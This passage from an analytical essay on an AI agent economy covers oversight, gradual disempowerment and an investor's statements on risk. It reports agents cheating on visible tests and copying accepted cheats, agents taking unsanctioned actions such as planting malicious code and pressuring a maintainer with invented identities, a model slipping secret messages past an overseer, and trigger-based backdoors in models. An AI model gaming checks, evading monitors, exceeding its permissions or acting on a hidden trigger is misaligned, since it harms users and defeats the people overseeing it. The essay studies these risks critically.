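The agents seem to have treated acceptance as permission. Agents working alone, before seeing any others cheat, cheated in 30 of 68 cases when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents in teams that had an empty record and were not told this cheated in 4 of 68. But agents could also learn from another's cheat how to pass the test, so rejecting it did not stop the copying. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. A supervisor may therefore have to hide bad work from other agents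 as well as reject it, though Vaid has not tested this.

The timing of warnings also mattered. After an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not yet marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if it already had. In networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, one planted cheater raised the cheating rate to 30% within a few rounds, while warnings kept it at 12%.

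The habit of cheating was not very durable. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. Restarting agents often might be an easy safeguard, but it would also erase the memory that Buhler wanted them to have.

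All of these agents were teammates on programming jobs, with no customers and no money at stake. In a market, a cheated buyer complains and an honest rival has a reason to expose the cheat. But a completed sale also marks acceptance, so a seller's agent that sees exaggerated listings win orders gets much the same signal as the agents in Vaid's teams. Nobody has yet shown whether it would respond in the same way. If it did, one agent's error would make the next agent's more likely, so their errors would not be independent.

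### How much people can supervise

One response is to give agents less freedom. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue that the risks to people grow with a system's autonomy. Their scale of autonomy starts with programs in which a model's output has no effect on the next step, and ends with agents that write and run their own code. At each level people give up some control, and the system can act on a mistake that someone would have caught.

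A test by the UK AI Security Institute, which Brunnermeier describes, supports their case. In August 2026, the institute reported that agents with internet access had taken 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. The testers had switched off the usual cyber safeguards, so the figures do not show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

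The risk depends on how much money an agent can move and how carefully people supervise it, as well as on its autonomy. An agent that can spend $50 without approval is less dangerous than one that can move $5 million with the approval of someone who is not paying attention. Requiring approval more often can even make supervision worse, leaving the firm with somebody to blame but no more control than before. Brunnermeier warns that people who approve too many requests stop reading them, and that people who do not understand a request approve it blindly.

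Close supervision is also hard to staff. If a thousand agents each make ten purchases an hour, a firm needs about 167 people to spend one minute on each purchase. If software picks out one purchase in a hundred for review, two people are enough. This is closer to the management Buhler had in mind, but the two reviewers see only what the software selects.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose such a system for whole markets. AI overseers would watch transactions as they happen and flag anything suspicious. A second layer of software could freeze an account or a payment while it gathered evidence, and human experts would judge only the most complex, novel or high-stakes cases. The AI reviewer's results in Vaid's experiment suggest that such overseers can be very good at spotting a known kind of cheating. They may do worse against agents that try to hide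 it. In a study that Hammond and colleagues cite, GPT-4 slipped secret messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time, although the researchers had told it to try.

People also could not always rely on switching the agents off. Automated traders supply most of the offers to buy and sell in financial markets. Brunnermeier points out that a sudden shutdown would leave trades half finished and that human traders could not replace the missing offers.

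### Losing influence without a takeover

The dangers discussed so far involve agents doing something their owners would not want. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if every AI system did as it was told and none tried to seize power. An economy of agents makes some steps of this argument more plausible than others.

The argument begins with the claim that economies serve people largely because they depend on people. People in rich countries can reliably buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages and customers have wages to spend. Consumer spending is about 70% of US GDP, and pay for labour is about 60%. An agent economy would not change this by itself. A restaurant's agent would still buy fish because diners want to eat it, and the profit would still go to the owner.

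In the argument's next step, AI takes over human work. Earlier machines automated narrow tasks and people moved on to more complex ones, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete for those too. Agents that search, negotiate and pay would replace some purchasing and sales staff, and Buhler said that companies were growing faster with fewer people. Total employment need not fall, though, because customers who save money can spend it on things that still take human work. The argument holds only if AI also does nearly all of that work more cheaply than people.

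If it does, wages shrink relative to everything else. In an economy that produces $100 and pays $60 of it in wages, if output tripled while labour's share fell to 10%, wages would fall to $30. People might still live well on dividends or government payments. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but direct a shrinking share of the economy. Under absolute disempowerment, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy until many could no longer afford necessities. As long as every agent has a human principal, though, its spending serves somebody, even if only a few very rich people. For AI to outbid everybody, some systems would have to spend on their own behalf, or their owners would have to lose track of what the systems were buying.

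Competition would also push people out of decisions, because strict human oversight makes a firm slower than competitors without it. The Microsoft marketplace provides some evidence for this. Sellers that did not answer first usually lost, and a seller that waited for a person to approve each quote would seldom have answered first. But a deadline for offers would remove most of that disadvantage, so the pressure comes partly from market rules, which people can change.

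Governments listen to citizens partly because they need their taxes and labour, and states funded by oil tend to depend on their citizens less. A government funded by AI profits might also depend on them less. It could replace lost wages with benefits, but people would then rely on a state that no longer needed them. Norway is a counterexample because it grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, though its democracy was well established before it found oil.

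Finally, Kulveit and colleagues argue that these losses reinforce each other until people cannot reverse them. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, which makes it easier to replace more of them. This is the least certain step in the argument, because workers who lose their jobs keep their votes, at least for a while, and may use them before the change is complete. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that such scenarios combine people's loss of influence with uninterrupted progress in AI. A political backlash could interrupt that progress.

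### Supervisors and sealed markets

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people will still have useful work. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, and a growing share of jobs to consist of telling AI what to do and keeping it under control. Factory workers went through a similar change when they moved from making things by hand to monitoring machines. Firms can also control AI through audits, limits on what a system can access and automatic shut-offs, so people would not have to watch every action. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the economy will keep needing people, and the second step of Kulveit and colleagues' argument is wrong.

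Whether firms keep human supervision depends largely on whether it saves more money than it costs. A reviewer who earns $40 an hour and checks 60 orders in that time costs about 67 cents per order. If one order in a hundred is wrong, the average mistake costs $200 and the reviewer catches 90% of them, each check saves $1.80 on average, so the firm keeps the reviewer. If the agents improve until only one order in a thousand is wrong, each check saves 18 cents, which is less than it costs, so the firm cuts the reviewer's job.

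Better agents therefore weaken the case for human supervisors, even when the supervisors are good at their work. The case remains strong where a single mistake could be ruinous, provided the firm itself would bear the loss. Even there, another AI system might do the checking for less money. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is most likely to hold for work where people continue to judge better than machines or where the law requires a person to decide.

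Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind put more faith in market design. They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked markets in which agents trade. Its permeability is how easily events inside it affect the human economy and vice versa. They expect a highly permeable one to emerge by default. As a warning, they cite the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading made US share prices collapse suddenly. In a permeable agent economy, a similar crash could affect shops and wages before anyone had time to react.

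They suggest making the boundary less permeable by giving agents their own currency and controlling its exchange for ordinary money. A crash in the agents' currency would then do less damage elsewhere. Brunnermeier proposes something similar for finance, with one market for slow, simple orders and another for fast AI trading. If the AI market failed, people could keep trading in the other one, and a regulator could switch off the AI traders without stopping all trade. Separating the markets would make trading less efficient in normal times.

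Tomašev and colleagues concede that an agent economy completely sealed off from the human one would be useless, because its money couldn't buy anything outside it. They add that no single company or government controls how permeable the boundary is. A firm that confined its agents to a separate economy would lose business to firms that did not, so many firms would have to agree to do it. Alipay's agents already spend ordinary money on a large scale, so such an agreement would now have to take away access that companies already have.

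Tomašev and colleagues recommend starting with supervised trials on small problems, such as running a university campus's energy grid. Such trials could show whether barriers stop a crash from spreading, but they would reveal much less about gradual disempowerment, because a barrier between currencies does not stop a firm from replacing its staff with agents. For workers who lose their jobs, Tomašev and colleagues propose retraining and a stronger social safety net, though they acknowledge evidence that retraining has significant limits.

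## What Buhler said about risk from August 2025 to September 2026

In the sixteen months after his May keynote, Buhler wrote more about people losing their jobs than about agents harming strangers. He also returned to security, which he treated as both a requirement for trade between agents and a business worth funding.

### Agents that shop

Shortly before his August video, Buhler described five ways AI could change shopping in Sequoia Capital's *The $1T Opportunity to Build the Next Amazon in Retail*. In one, people buy goods inside a chat with ChatGPT or Claude, and shops connect to the chat through MCP servers, much as apps connect to a phone. In another, a retailer sends a household goods it might want before anyone orders them and charges only for what the household keeps, so the retailer bears the cost of wrong guesses.

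Buhler mentions Project Vend, in which an AI agent ran a small shop in Anthropic's offices, as a precedent. He says the agent "mostly failed" but credits it with trying to predict what customers would want. He does not say why it failed or what a retailer should do differently.

The most intrusive version puts cameras in kitchen cupboards. When the tea runs low, the system orders more, and when the calendar shows a dinner party, it picks a recipe and buys the missing ingredients. Buhler acknowledges "greater privacy risks" but suggests no remedy, such as keeping the images inside the home. He also doesn't say whether the household could return an unwanted delivery, although automatic ordering removes a chance to notice mistakes before the purchase.

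Buhler discusses trust more in the essay's history of retail than in its forecast. In 1861, John Wanamaker introduced fixed prices and returns at his Philadelphia store. In 1879, James Ritty invented the cash register, the "Incorruptible Cashier", to stop his staff from stealing. Cash registers later helped chain stores spread, because owners could track sales in shops they rarely visited. Agents that shop would similarly need a way to undo bad purchases and a record they can't alter, but Buhler doesn't apply this history to them.

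### Security as a condition of trade and a market

Sequoia Capital released *The $10 Trillion AI Revolution*, a video of Buhler's talk on AI and the US service industry, on 28 August 2025. The short accompanying text mentions no risks. The blogger Tonuno gives the fullest summary of the talk in *Sequoia Capital*. The summary is not fully reliable, since it misnames XBOW as "Expo" and gives AI's share of a $10 trillion market as both 0.2% and about $2 billion, which would be 0.02%.

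By Tonuno's account, Buhler saw opportunities for security companies at every stage, from developing a model to protecting its users from being misled. He imagined several security agents guarding each person and each AI agent. Software agents take up no room and cost much less than human bodyguards, so more people could afford several.

The May keynote had presented security as a condition of the agent economy. The guards make security a product. A restaurant might pay for one guard to confirm the wholesaler's identity and another to screen messages for hidden instructions. The restaurant could then trade with strangers, and the company selling the guards would earn money from each buyer.

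Guards help more when they make different mistakes from the agents they protect. If the buying agent misses one fraudulent offer in ten, and a guard independently misses one in ten, one in a hundred gets past both. If the two run on the same model and miss the same offers, one in ten still gets through.

XBOW is one such business. According to Tonuno, Buhler praised it for competing with human hackers on HackerOne, a platform where companies reward people who report security flaws. Buhler and his colleague Lauren Reeder wrote in an earlier Sequoia Capital announcement, *Partnering with XBOW*, that the company's software finds a flaw, demonstrates how an attacker could use it and advises on how to fix it. They wrote that it solved 75% of a set of web security tests without human help. Skilled human testers are scarce, and nearly two-thirds of organisations with testing programmes named hiring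 as their biggest problem.

AI increases demand for what XBOW sells by making software less secure. Sequoia Capital's *XBOW CEO and GitHub Copilot Creator Oege de Moor*, a podcast episode on which Buhler introduced XBOW's founder, includes the argument that AI models learn from old public code full of security holes and so produce more code with holes. Attackers also use AI to work faster.

Buhler has a direct financial interest in security companies. He and Reeder led XBOW's $20 million seed round, according to XBOW. The Machine Herald (2026), a site that publishes machine-written news, reports that XBOW raised another $120 million in March 2026 at a valuation above $1 billion. *S Ventures*, from SentinelOne, another investor in that round, also lists Sequoia among the backers. Sequoia Capital says it has also backed two other security companies, Irregular and Apex Security.

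An investor can still profit by reducing a risk. If XBOW finds a security flaw in the wholesaler's ordering system before a thief does, the wholesaler and its customers benefit along with Sequoia.

But businesses mostly pay to avoid their own losses. A bank will pay to keep thieves out of its accounts, but a household has little reason to pay for software that stops its savings agent from joining a bank run, because one household's restraint would not save the bank. Unless the law makes somebody pay, a market for security will do much more to prevent theft than to prevent harm that many agents cause together.

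In the video, Tonuno also describes a salesperson who has one agent for each client, checks samples of the agents' work, corrects mistakes and sets the strategy. One person could get 100 or even 1,000 times as much done, with less certainty about each result. If 1,000 agents each send ten messages a day, one message in a hundred contains a serious error, and the salesperson reads one in a hundred at random, they will find, on average, one of the day's 100 errors, and the other 99 will reach clients.

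Over a few weeks, those samples would show roughly how often the agents go wrong and which instructions need fixing. That is good enough for follow-up emails, where an apology repairs most mistakes, but much less suitable for payments.

### Spring and summer 2026

Buhler spoke again at AI Ascent on 20 April 2026. In his part of Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026), he argues that AI will do to cognitive work what the Industrial Revolution did to manual labour, but faster and on a larger scale. Hunter G's *Sequoia's 'This is AGI' talk, distilled* also mentions "dark factories", where agents work without any human involvement. It does not name the speakers, but the passage is part of a discussion of agents, which was Sonya Huang's subject, so it is not evidence of Buhler's view of oversight.

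In July he turned to the models that agents run on. In *America's Open-Model Paradox*, Meyer and Buhler (2026) warn that American companies depend on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The share of new open-model adaptations based on Qwen, a Chinese model family, rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% by February 2026. A company can keep a model it has downloaded, but it would fall behind if China stopped releasing better ones. Meyer and Buhler cite a Reuters report that Chinese authorities had discussed limiting foreign access to advanced models, including unreleased ones, though China had announced no final policy.

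Meyer and Buhler also worry about backdoors, harmful behaviour that a model shows only in response to a secret trigger. A buying agent with a backdoor could pass every test, then pay a thief when an invoice contains a certain phrase. The weights do not reveal what data the model was trained on, and implanted behaviour can survive further training. Meyer and Buhler do not accuse any Chinese developer of planting a backdoor. They consider the risk acceptable for many consumer products but not for defence, intelligence or critical infrastructure.

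Their main remedy is to let American companies train on the outputs of the best American models, which OpenAI and Anthropic now forbid. The labs would sell this right to verified buyers and would meter and audit their access. They could withhold the most dangerous biological and cyber capabilities. If too few labs agreed, the government could make such sales a condition of major federal AI contracts. Labs would also keep making it harder for foreign companies to copy their models this way.

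This is the most detailed policy proposal in Buhler's writing from these months. It would reduce dependence on China, but inspecting a model's weights can't rule out a backdoor, whether the model is American or Chinese. A customer would mainly gain a supplier that American courts can reach. The essay also praises Reflection, a developer of open models that could benefit from the plan, without mentioning that Sequoia has invested in it.

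### Jobs and the five-year transition

Buhler's longest discussion of harm to people is in Sequoia Capital's *The Cognitive Revolution*, which he posted on X around 1 September 2026. He expects machines to do 99.9% of cognitive work in the near future, mainly because they will do vastly more of it, not because people will think less. He is optimistic about total employment. More than 75% of American workers farmed in 1800 and about 1% do now, yet the farmers' descendants found work as radiologists and flight attendants.

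Buhler also says that many individuals will lose. Lancashire's handloom weavers did not become locomotive engineers, and their losses lasted a generation. He cites "Engels' pause", the economic historian Robert Allen's name for a period when British wages lagged behind productivity. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose 46% while real wages rose 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose 90% and real wages rose 123%.

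Buhler's figures show that wages had still not caught up with productivity by 1900, though he concludes that they caught up and then outpaced it. Output per worker that year was 1.46 × 1.90, or about 2.8 times its 1780 level, while wages were 1.12 × 2.23, or about 2.5 times theirs. Wages grew faster than output per worker only after 1840, when a weaver who was 20 in 1780 would have been 80.

Buhler thinks a pause is avoidable and points to growing demand for software engineers, whose work is among the most exposed to AI. His main worry is speed. Farming families once had about forty years to move into factory work, he writes, while workers today may have only five to make a similar change. He says the central policy question of the next two decades is how to help people change as fast as their jobs do. He says education, retraining and safety nets were built for a slower pace but proposes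 no new policy to replace them. Cheap AI tutors, which he discusses in the same essay, could help people learn new work if there are jobs for them afterwards.

The August video had treated the same jobs as a market. According to Tonuno, Sequoia ranked occupations by the number of workers times their median salary, then matched some of them to companies it had funded. An occupation with three million workers earning $90,000 each would count as a $270 billion opportunity. Some of that money could come from replacing workers, but Buhler also expects cheap services to attract new customers, as online software did when the business software market grew from $350 billion to $650 billion.

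In the September essay, Buhler also says he thinks people will keep their economic value longest in wanting things, choosing between them, being accountable for the choice and earning others' trust. "The machine can draft the treaty," he writes. "Someone still has to sign it." A government can spend months reading a treaty before signing it, but the owner of a thousand purchasing agents may have only seconds to review each order. Buhler doesn't say what a signer should check or what the signer would owe if the agent made a mistake.

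He is equally brief about misuse. He notes that the industries that built the railways eventually produced atomic bombs, and that AI will also have both peaceful and military uses. Safeguards came late in the Industrial Revolution, and he hopes they will come earlier with AI, but he names none in the essay.

### His statements sorted by risk

In the table, "discusses" means that Buhler develops an argument about a risk or offers a remedy, and "touches on" means that he mentions it briefly. "Not found" applies only to his three essays and the written summaries of his two talks. He may have raised other risks on stage, since summaries omit much of a talk. The table leaves out his October 2025 interview with Bloomberg and his essay on Netflix, "The Abundance Paradox".

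| Risk | Treatment | What he says, or the nearest he comes |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Discusses | Guard agents for people and agents; backdoors in open models |
| Reliability | Discusses | Less certain results, which people sample and correct |
| Jobs | Discusses | Lasting losses for some workers; perhaps five years to adapt |
| Accountability | Touches on | Somebody still has to sign |
| Liability | Not found | Nearest: a retailer that charges only for goods the customer keeps |
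| Group effects | Not found | Nearest: many companies' reliance on Chinese models |
| Loss of control | Not found | Nearest: a mention of public talk about superintelligence |

Buhler has evidence of group effects but draws a different conclusion from it. If most new adaptations of open models start from Qwen, one hidden flaw could affect thousands of products at once. He and Meyer treat this reliance on Qwen as dependence on China, but the same danger would exist if everyone switched to a single American model.

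Buhler's September essay opens with his commute in a driverless Waymo. He says Waymos have one-seventeenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. A fleet with that record could still stop all at once if every car received the same faulty update.

In the September essay, Buhler mentions superintelligence and self-improving AI only as part of an anxious public mood. He calls his view "far from dizzying". He replies to critics who say that this time is different by arguing that machines have surpassed people before, citing the stove and the aeroplane. These examples answer the claim that no machine has ever taken over something uniquely human. But a stove does not make decisions or negotiate, so the comparison offers little evidence about whether people could stop or correct an agent that does both.
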